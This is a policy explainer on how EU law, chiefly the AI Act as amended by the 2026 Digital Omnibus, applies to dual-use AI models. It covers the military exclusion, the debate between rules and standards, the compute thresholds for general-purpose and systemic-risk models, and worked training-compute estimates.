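# Simpler and more predictable rules for dual-use AI models in Europe

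## What dual-use AI models are and which European laws apply to them

A dual-use AI model is an AI model whose abilities people can put to both beneficial and seriously harmful use. For example, a hospital's security team can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in the program that holds its patient records, but a criminal can run the same search to break in. The work is nearly identical until someone writes a patch or an attack, so a developer cannot simply remove the harmful part of the ability and keep the rest. Similarly, a model that helps a laboratory design proteins for vaccines could also help someone design a pathogen that evades a vaccine.

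The European Union (EU) has no single law for dual-use AI models. Instead, several laws, written at different times and for different purposes, each cover part of how companies make, sell or use them. The most important is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify how the rules work in practice.

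"Dual-use" has a narrower meaning in export law than in AI policy. In export law, it describes an item with both civil and military uses, such as a sensor that suits both a factory and a missile. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, controls the export, brokering, transit and transfer of such items, and technical assistance with them. Writers on defence use the term in the same way. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, calls many AI applications dual-use because civilians and armies can both deploy them. In AI policy, a dual-use model is one that can be used for both benefit and harm, whoever the user is. The two meanings overlap considerably, since both armies and criminals may want a model that finds flaws, but a model that writes convincing fraud emails is dual-use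 in the AI-policy sense even though no army needs it. From here on, "dual-use" has the AI-policy meaning, and "civil-military" refers to the older one.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

Much of European AI law depends on the difference between a model and a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a workable distinction. A model consists of an architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers (also called weights) set during training. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system through which people used it in 2023. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" (a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks), but it does not define "AI model" itself. Sun and colleagues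 found a similar imbalance across the field, with 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models.

The difference between a model and a system can determine what an authority's order achieves. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in the country, saying that OpenAI had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in how it collected and processed the personal data behind GPT-3.5. The authority let the service resume after OpenAI added disclosures. Both the ban and the remedy concerned the system. Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may already have been inside the model, which the remedy did not change.

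The AI Act assigns duties by role. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's current wording, which defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in private life. In the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, for example, the developer of a tool for screening CVs is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. In the legal sense, only a system can be deployed, not a model on its own. A company that builds a security scanner on someone else's model is a "downstream provider" and is responsible for the scanner.

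An organisation that develops an AI system and then uses it is both its provider and its deployer, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), which do not bind the courts. A hospital that downloads a model and builds its own scanner around it could well hold both roles.

A provider's control over a model depends on how it releases the model. A closed model stays on the provider's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The provider can filter those requests and cut off users who abuse the model. It can also admit only vetted users, as the American company Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Its provider cannot recall the copies and generally cannot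 see how people use them.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's API, which has safety filtering. The larger versions should do better on hard tasks, but all three have the same core functions, so the filtering restricts access to only part of what the family can do.

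### Six laws that can apply to one model

If a company sells a flaw-finding model, and tools based on it, to a hospital, a bank and a customer outside the EU, all of the following laws can apply.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; providers and deployers of AI systems | Placing a model or system on the EU market, or using a system in the EU | The Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models; national authorities for most systems |
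| Dual-Use Regulation (EU) 2021/821 | Exporters, brokers and suppliers of technical assistance | Sending a listed civil-military item, including software or technology, out of the EU; for some end uses, an unlisted one too | National licensing authorities and customs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of hardware and software products | Making such a product available on the EU market | National market surveillance authorities |
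| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Operating in a listed sector | National cybersecurity authorities |
| DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and their critical technology suppliers | Running a financial business on information technology | Financial supervisors, national and European |
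| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data, for themselves or for others | Processing personal data, in training or in use | National data protection authorities |

Only the AI Act has rules aimed at the model itself. NIS2 and DORA apply indirectly, through the buyer. The hospital and the bank must manage the risks of any technology they bring in, including a powerful AI tool. For the bank, DORA replaces the matching NIS2 duties. The Cyber Resilience Act may cover the company's scanner as a software product. It also covers the makers of other programs in which the model finds flaws, who must deal with those flaws even if they didn't ask anyone to look for them.

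These laws apply together, and complying with one rarely ensures compliance with another. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR essentially unchanged, and the European Commission warns that a practice the Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under data protection or employment law. NIS2 requirements also vary by country because NIS2 is a directive, which each member state implements through its own legislation. Member states had until 18 October 2024 to pass that legislation, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance.

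Three kinds of authority recur in these laws. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and its acts are legally the Commission's. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, has existed since 2005 and helps governments and companies apply the cybersecurity laws but does not impose fines. National authorities do most of the remaining enforcement, and a country may have separate authorities for products, personal data, cybersecurity, finance and exports.

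Even within the AI Act, national enforcement is fragmented. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, the power to enforce them was "highly scattered" among authorities. The Omnibus has centralised some of this work. NetLaw's *The EU’s AI Act Is Already Changing* notes that the AI Office now has exclusive competence over certain AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

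### How the AI Act reaches dual-use models

The AI Act has no "dual-use" category. Most of it classifies AI systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring or selecting job applicants. The ability to find software flaws does not by itself make a system high-risk.

The AI Act covers dual-use abilities through its rules on "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security, and it must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the main indicator is training compute above a fixed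 threshold. Providers of such models must assess and mitigate the risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so.

Recital 110 shows that these rules are meant for dual-use abilities. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to weapons development, and offensive cyber capabilities such as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The rules are therefore meant to cover the ability to find software flaws, provided that the model belongs to the class they apply to.

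That proviso can let a dangerous model through. A model can be classed as posing systemic risk only if it first counts as general-purpose, and a specialised model may not, however strong it is in its own field. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this happens with ESM3. They judge that the model could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, yet the Act does not appear to regulate it in any meaningful way, largely because it works in protein sequences and not in human language. They describe the count of four as subjective and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to real-world risk. The legal gap does not depend on that count, because even a far more dangerous specialised model would first have to count as general-purpose.

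### The exclusion for defence and national security

The AI Act leaves defence to the member states. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of whether the operator is a ministry or a private contractor. Most of the difficulty in applying this test comes from the word "exclusively".

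Recital 24 of the AI Act deals with systems that have both civilian and military uses. The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, quoted in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), says that the Act "does not explicitly address" such systems, which is a fair description of its articles. The European Commission reads the recital to mean that a system with both an excluded and a civilian purpose falls within the Act, so the provider must make it comply, while the army's own use stays outside. A company that sells the same flaw-finding system to a hospital and an army must therefore meet the Act's civilian duties for it, even though the army's use may be secret.

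The order of the sales affects who has to ensure compliance. The Act does not apply to a system that the company builds for the army alone, but it does apply if a civilian hospital later uses that system, even temporarily. Under the Commission's guidelines, the hospital then has to make sure that the system complies, although it had no part in building it and may have no access to the records. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. These points can both be true, because a military certificate may show that a system works reliably without showing where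 its training data came from.

It is even less clear how the military exclusion applies to models. It covers "AI systems", whereas the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release cover "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a general-purpose model that a company sells only to armies stays within the Act, even though every system the armies build on it falls outside. The opening words of Article 2(3) support the opposite reading, because they preserve the member states' competence over national security. The question matters because a flaw-finding tool may well not be high-risk, in which case the heaviest duties that apply are those on the model. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

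The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, exempts products that a manufacturer develops or modifies exclusively for national security or defence (European Union, 2024). The exemption therefore depends much more on how the product came about than on who uses it now. *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*, a guide by the German law firm Lutz Abel, gives the example of a network monitoring tool made for the civilian mass market. Even if the German army buys it off the shelf, the manufacturer must still meet all its obligations under the Act. The same product can therefore be covered by one law and exempt from the other, at least for its military use.

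Dual-use AI products are common and probably becoming more so. Romansky describes civil-military AI as one of the biggest categories that armed forces buy. Since February 2026, a German procurement law has required the army to look for commercially available products when it researches the market. Besliu reports that the Spanish company Indra markets IndraMind for both defence operations and civil infrastructure, and leads EU-GUARDIAN, an EU-funded project worth €13.5 million that automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

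The meaning of "national security" is also uncertain. The Court of Justice ties it to the essential functions of the state and to threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. Police work, including the protection of public security, stays within the AI Act. According to a contribution on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, national security and police work are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a government agency that uses a flaw-finding system to keep a foreign intelligence service out of hospital networks is arguably protecting national security, but if it uses the same system against a ransomware gang, it is probably doing police work. The agency may not know which kind of attacker it is dealing with when it starts scanning.

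## The case for predictable rules and the case for flexible ones

People who ask for "simpler" AI rules can mean three things. A simple law has few, short rules. A predictable law lets a company tell in advance how the authorities will treat it. A light law imposes few duties. Political debate tends to conflate these qualities, though a law can easily have one without the others.

A duty to "take appropriate measures against misuse" is very simple but not predictable, because a company that sells a flaw-finding model could not tell from it whether to vet every customer or merely publish terms of use. A ban on publishing the weights of any AI model would be both simple and predictable, but extremely burdensome.

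Simplicity and predictability do not always go together. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the July 2026 law, promised a dozen further pieces of guidance on the AI Act, on matters from incident reports to the overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act. If the guidance is good, companies will understand their obligations better, but they will have more to read. The Act imposes no duties on work covered by its research exemptions, but the Commission's consultations showed that people needed guidance on how far those exemptions reach, for example in pre-clinical work on medicines.

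### The economics of rules and standards

Predictability depends heavily on whether a law uses rules or standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case afterwards. The AI Act uses both. Its compute threshold for systemic risk is a rule, while its requirement that high-risk systems have "appropriate" accuracy and security is a standard.

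Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer before anyone acts. Standards usually cost more to use, because each company has to interpret the standard when it decides what to do, and an authority or court then has to apply it to what the company did. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act in line with a rule, because finding out what it requires costs them less. Complexity is a separate question in this analysis, because a rule can have fifty pages of exceptions and a standard can list twenty factors to weigh.

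In an invented example, a rule on testing models before release costs 10 units to write and 0.1 units each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 2 units to write and 1 unit each time. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* units and the standard 2 + *n*. The standard is cheaper for up to eight cases (10 against 10.8 at eight), and the rule is cheaper from the ninth (10.9 against 11). After a hundred cases, the rule has cost 20 units and the standard 102.

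Now suppose that models change so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every year, at the full cost of 10 each time, while the standard can stay as it is. With five cases a year for five years, the rule costs 52.5 and the standard 27. Without the rewriting, the rule would have cost 12.5. The annually rewritten rule needs about eleven cases every year to cost less than the standard over those five years, whereas the permanent rule needed nine in total.

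By this calculation, standards look like the cheaper way to regulate the most capable dual-use AI models, because few companies develop them and the models change within months. Hospitals and small software firms that build on these models have more to gain from rules, because they are far more numerous and face many of the same questions.

The cost of applying a standard can also fall if the authority publishes its decisions, because companies can look up how it answered the same question before. But a company usually knows its own compliance costs better than the authority does, and under a standard of "reasonable" effort it can gain by overstating them.

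The example leaves out mistakes, which may matter more than anything it includes. A fixed rule catches some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, possibly including the protein-design model ESM3. A few misses hardly matter in a parking rule, but missing a single model that makes a biological attack easier could cost more than all the drafting and legal advice combined. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping some flexible standard to back up any fixed threshold.

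### Legal certainty in EU law

EU law has its own principle of predictability, called legal certainty. In *Vereniging voor Energie, Milieu en Water and Others* (2005), a judgment about the Dutch electricity market, the European Court of Justice stated that rules with negative consequences for individuals must be clear and precise, and that people subject to them must be able to predict how they will apply. In a case about EU funding, the European Court of Justice (2007) added that people must be able to ascertain "unequivocally" what their rights and obligations are.

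The electricity case also shows the limits of the protection. In 1989 and 1990 a Dutch company signed long-term contracts to import power, when no one else could import it for public supply. The EU later opened the market, but in 2000 the Dutch regulator still reserved 1,500 of the 3,200 megawatts of cross-border capacity for those contracts. Other companies objected, and the importer's successor invoked legal certainty.

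The European Court of Justice ruled against the successor, holding that nobody can rely on the law never changing. Legal certainty requires only that the legislature take account of traders' particular situations and, where appropriate, adapt how the new rules apply to them. The EU had done so by letting member states request a transitional exemption, which the Netherlands never used. The judges also repeated that a "prudent and circumspect" trader who could have foreseen a change cannot claim a legitimate expectation that it would not happen.

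By this reasoning, the provider of a dual-use model could hardly complain that the EU had changed which models count as posing systemic risk, but it might have a case if heavy new duties took effect without giving it time to adapt. The principle does not obviously rule out words like "appropriate" either. In *Beyond Predictability*, Elina Paunio describes legal certainty as combining two values that sometimes conflict, formal predictability, which suggests law that is settled beforehand, and substantive acceptability, which depends on context.

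### Devices that leave room for correction

EU lawmakers have several ways to give companies a firm starting point that can still be challenged. One is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the authority draws from an easily checked fact unless someone shows otherwise. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. A company can check from the start whether its model is above the threshold, and expensive arguments about risk arise only in unusual cases.

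Safe harbours describe conduct that the authority will accept. The Act's main example is the technical standards that European standards bodies write, as Zach Meyers explains in the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard, the authorities presume that any company following it complies with the Act. (Despite the name, a technical standard is closer to a rule in Kaplow's sense, because it spells out in advance what to do.) Until technical standards exist for general-purpose models, providers can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. A company may take another route, but it must then show that the route is good enough.

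Meyers sees a further benefit in writing these documents together with industry, since AI companies know much more than public authorities about how their models work. Companies could use this role to write themselves easy terms, but Meyers argues that the Commission can reject standards that lack credibility, which would leave the companies without a presumption of conformity. This gives companies a real incentive to write credible standards, but only if the Commission has enough expertise to recognise a weak one.

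A delegated act lets the Commission change a defined part of a law without a full new legislative procedure, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This makes rules cheaper to update. In the invented example, if each of the four yearly rewrites costs 2 units instead of 10, the rule costs 20.5 units over the five years, again less than the standard's 27.

This speed makes the rules less predictable for companies. The Centre for European Reform objects that the Commission can add new "high-risk" uses and change which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A company may therefore design a product that nobody considers risky and later find it tightly supervised. Meyers asks only that the Commission publish guidelines on whether and how it intends to use these powers, not that lawmakers remove them.

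Fixed review dates could meet part of the same concern. If the Commission had to reconsider a threshold every January and give six months' notice of any change, companies would know when to expect a new threshold, though not what it would be. The Commission would still need a separate power to act at once if a model turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

### Who wants clearer or fewer rules

Much of the public case for simplification comes from trade associations, which ask for rules that are both more predictable and lighter. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, an association of digital technology companies, proposes to stop sector-specific EU measures from going beyond the AI Act and to end member states' power to add obligations of their own. These changes would help a company that sells the same tool in several countries to know what it must do. The association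 would also abolish the registration of AI systems and replace the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights with the GDPR's data protection assessment, which would mainly reduce the work of complying.

DIGITALEUROPE also wants to end the right that authorities have, in certain situations, to see source code, including the Commission's right to see the code of general-purpose models. It argues that authorities lack the means to protect the code and that a leak would expose vulnerabilities. The risk is real, and models that find flaws quickly make it worse. But removing the right would not make providers' duties clearer, and it would make the AI Office more dependent on what providers choose to show it.

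DIGITALEUROPE also wants models already on the market to be exempt from new obligations until their developers change them significantly. Otherwise, it argues, companies may withdraw older models because compliance costs more than the models bring in. Companies could easily predict whether the exemption applied if the test for a significant change were clear. But the exemption would also cover older dual-use models that can write working attacks, even though being released before the deadline doesn't make them safer.

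CCIA Europe represents computer, communications and internet companies. In *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), it asks lawmakers to clarify that a product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Where the two laws have the same requirements, this would remove duplicate work with little loss of protection. But the overlap is only partial, because accuracy is not mainly a cybersecurity matter.

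CCIA also objects to lighter treatment for smaller companies, arguing that size is a poor proxy for risk. That is a good point about dual-use models, since a small laboratory can build a dangerous one. CCIA concludes that every company should get the lighter treatment, but its premise would equally support giving it to none, or only to companies whose products pose little risk.

The Centre for European Reform takes a position between the associations and the Act's defenders. Meyers criticises the complicated mix of enforcement bodies and the Commission's discretion, but defends the Act's open-ended duties. Providers must "mitigate" systemic risks but need not eliminate them. Because the Act uses words like "appropriate", its requirements can rise as better safeguards become available, without an amendment. Meyers also doubts that complex regulation is the main reason for Europe's poor record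 in technology investment, and notes that American firms report business regulation as a barrier to investment more often than European firms do.

### The objections to loosening

The most direct objections come from civil society groups interviewed for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Many of these groups first criticised the AI Act but now defend it against calls for deregulation. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights organisation, called the Act a "democratic achievement" that lets society counter the power of technology companies.

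Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that many of the delays were closely linked to the companies themselves. He found it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for them to cause delays and then cite these as a reason to reopen the whole discussion. Another group criticised the unclear boundary of the high-risk category as a loophole through which companies could opt out, so companies are not the only ones with an interest in clear rules.

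These groups are mainly concerned with fundamental rights, in areas such as biometric surveillance, and less with cyberattacks or pathogens. For dual-use models, safety is a further argument against relying on fixed limits alone. A list of dangerous abilities goes out of date as models gain new ones, and developers who know the precise limit can stay just below it. In the interviews, Hacker and colleagues found companies that avoided high-risk products and others that positioned themselves to minimise their exposure to regulation, which gives some reason to take the second problem seriously.

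Vague duties have a similar weakness when nobody enforces them. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, told the researchers that firms that take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage because they invest in compliance while others ignore the law and wait for supervisors to appear. Flexible rules therefore protect the public only if an authority is ready to interpret and enforce them.

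Companies and civil society groups agreed on more than the public debate suggests. Both wanted timely guidance, technical standards and institutional support. They disagreed mostly about which duties should exist at all. Clarifying the existing duties would probably meet much less resistance than removing them.

### What the cost evidence measures

Hacker and colleagues drew their evidence from 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose people from different kinds of organisation, and two of the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes. This is a sound way to learn what problems people see, but it cannot show how common the problems are or what they cost, and the study did not measure compliance costs in money. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to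 the researchers, which may have affected who took part.

The most concrete complaints were about duplication. The online bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German risk-management rules it already follows. Tiplu, a medical software company, said that legal uncertainty affects its contracts. Customers now ask it to promise that a product meets all legal requirements that may apply, "currently and in the future", which no supplier can know.

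Some statements are better evidence of how people experience the law than of what it contains. Zerhusen spoke of "nearly a thousand pages of legal text", but the AI Act itself takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal. Guidelines and related laws add many more, and a small company without a lawyer may not care much which pages belong to the Act. But someone who wants to reduce the burden needs to know whether it comes from the Act or from these other texts.

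The main official figure is a European Commission forecast that its Omnibus proposal would bring "possible savings" of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, national administrations and the public together. The details are not in the explanatory memorandum but in a separate staff document, which often builds on the original impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment for the proposal. It said that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare.

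That reasoning is weak because at least one amendment had obvious alternatives. Lawmakers could postpone the high-risk duties to a fixed date, tie them to the technical standards or leave the timetable unchanged. The Commission did consult widely. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 to a later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized companies. But these exercises covered the whole package of digital reforms, and people with complaints have more reason to respond.

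The estimate also has little bearing on the strongest dual-use models, because the main measures concern high-risk systems, staff training, registration and smaller companies, and leave in place the duties on models with systemic risk. The figure is not a net gain for society, because the Commission expected to need 53 full-time staff for its own new tasks, 15 of them redeployed, and did not estimate the cost of harm that might occur while protections were on hold.

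### The Omnibus deadlines as a test

The Omnibus shows that even a date can be hard to make predictable. Under the original AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. Companies expected to rely on technical standards to comply, but the standards were late. The Commission had originally set a deadline of April 2025 for them. By June 2025, according to DIGITALEUROPE, the standards bodies' internal estimates suggested that the first might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. Many companies would therefore have had to comply before the standards they were relying on were ready.

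Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, when the duties began to apply would depend on whether standards or other support tools were ready. According to CCIA Europe, the Commission would decide when the support was sufficient. The duties would apply six months after that decision for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and twelve months after it for regulated products. If no decision came in time, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

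Industry groups disagreed on this. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for an automatic link to standards, with each requirement taking effect twelve months after the relevant standard came out. CCIA called the Commission's version complex and arbitrary, and asked lawmakers to drop the trigger and keep the two final dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

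Each side could fairly claim to be defending predictability. With a fixed date, a company knows when its duties begin, but it may not have a standard to follow by then. Tying the date to standards ensures that the company has the instructions first, but leaves the start date uncertain. The Commission's version made the date even less certain because it depended on an official's judgement that the support was sufficient, and six months is a short time to change a product.

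Fixing the date may also have delayed the protections. If the full set of standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had approved it at once, the duties for hiring and credit tools would have started in June 2027 under the proposal. Under the final law, they start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. Lawmakers therefore gave up a possible six months of protection so that companies could plan for a fixed date.

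The Omnibus postponed the first set of duties by 16 months, but it became law only in July 2026, weeks before they were due to apply. From November 2025 until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that the Commission had proposed to move. In January, CCIA suggested putting the deadlines in a separate proposal if the negotiations dragged on. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, which gave an advantage to those that had gambled on a delay.

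The Court of Justice would probably not help companies that prepared for the original deadline. The proposal was public, so a prudent company could foresee the change, and postponing a company's duties is not in itself a negative consequence for it. But even a lawful postponement can make the next deadline less believable. DIGITALEUROPE recalls that the EU delayed its medical devices law by a year in April 2020, about a month before it was due to apply, and later extended the timetable several more times. A company that remembers this may reasonably wait to see whether the December 2027 deadline holds.

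The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, whose providers already had duties when the Commission made its proposal, so it gave the developer of a powerful flaw-finding model no extra time. But the same problem could arise if the EU tied that developer's duties to tests that do not yet exist. Lawmakers would again have to choose between a fixed date that might arrive before the tests and a trigger whose date nobody knows. In the meantime, people could be using a dual-use model's most dangerous abilities.

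## Deciding which models the rules cover

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so the main uncertainty for the developer of a flaw-finding model is whether those duties cover it. If the model counts as general-purpose, its provider has duties on documentation and copyright. If it also poses systemic risk, the provider must test for dangers such as cyberattacks and reduce them.

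### Which models count as general-purpose

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so it does little to help the developer of a borderline model decide whether the model qualifies.

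The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs mainly because a model that generates language can also use it to store knowledge and reason. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but developers can estimate it fairly easily, and nobody could write a complete list of tasks to check instead.

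The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The Commission counts computer code as text, so a cybersecurity model that can only find flaws in code could meet the threshold and still be too narrow for the Act's rules on models. This exception would not cover a general coding assistant that is also good at finding flaws.

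The Commission has already raised this threshold once. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. Three months later, the Commission set the final figure ten times higher because academic groups and non-profits had built the smaller models among its examples only for research.

The European Commission does not seem to have revised its guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, probably by mistake, but reports the same threshold of 10^23. The Commission's official publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them 18 July 2025.

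### From general-purpose to systemic risk

The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and does not mark any change to this rule from the Omnibus.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This period can begin before the model exists, because developers reserve computing power long before a large training run and the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total they will use before the run starts.

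The provider may contest the presumption in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can use actual or forecast benchmark results, for example. Safeguards do not count, because the European Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses the risk the filters are meant to reduce. This is sensible for dual-use models, since users sometimes find ways around filters.

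A provider must still meet its duties while it argues its case, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A provider with a good case could therefore spend months on duties that the Commission then lifts. Even after a favourable decision, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They include the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high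 impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria, so a provider cannot calculate whether its model will be designated. The criteria based on user numbers are also a poor measure of dual-use danger. A model that finds software flaws might be available to only 50 vetted companies, but a single stolen copy could do great harm.

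A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a hospital could check whether a model it plans to use is listed.

This procedure is especially hard to predict for capable models trained with little compute. Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and the duties apply as soon as it has those capabilities. But under the Commission's guidelines, only compute-based criteria currently trigger the duty to notify. A small developer whose model matches the best ones could therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks without having to notify anyone, and without an official test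 to determine whether these duties apply.

### Working out the compute

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

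6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. For a developer that uses 15 trillion tokens, the line falls at about 111 billion parameters.

Some large models use only part of their network for each token. For such models, the formula uses only the active parameters, which can greatly change the result, as the third of these invented models shows.

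| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all active | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, all active | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400 billion parameters, a tenth active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

Providers may use any estimation method they believe to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 thus leaves some doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on. This grey area is fairly small by legal standards, and a developer can often avoid it by planning a slightly smaller or larger training run.

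Deciding which computation to include is harder. The European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour). If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it should count the computation used to generate all 100. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does training a larger model from which the new one learned.

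Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the second row, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

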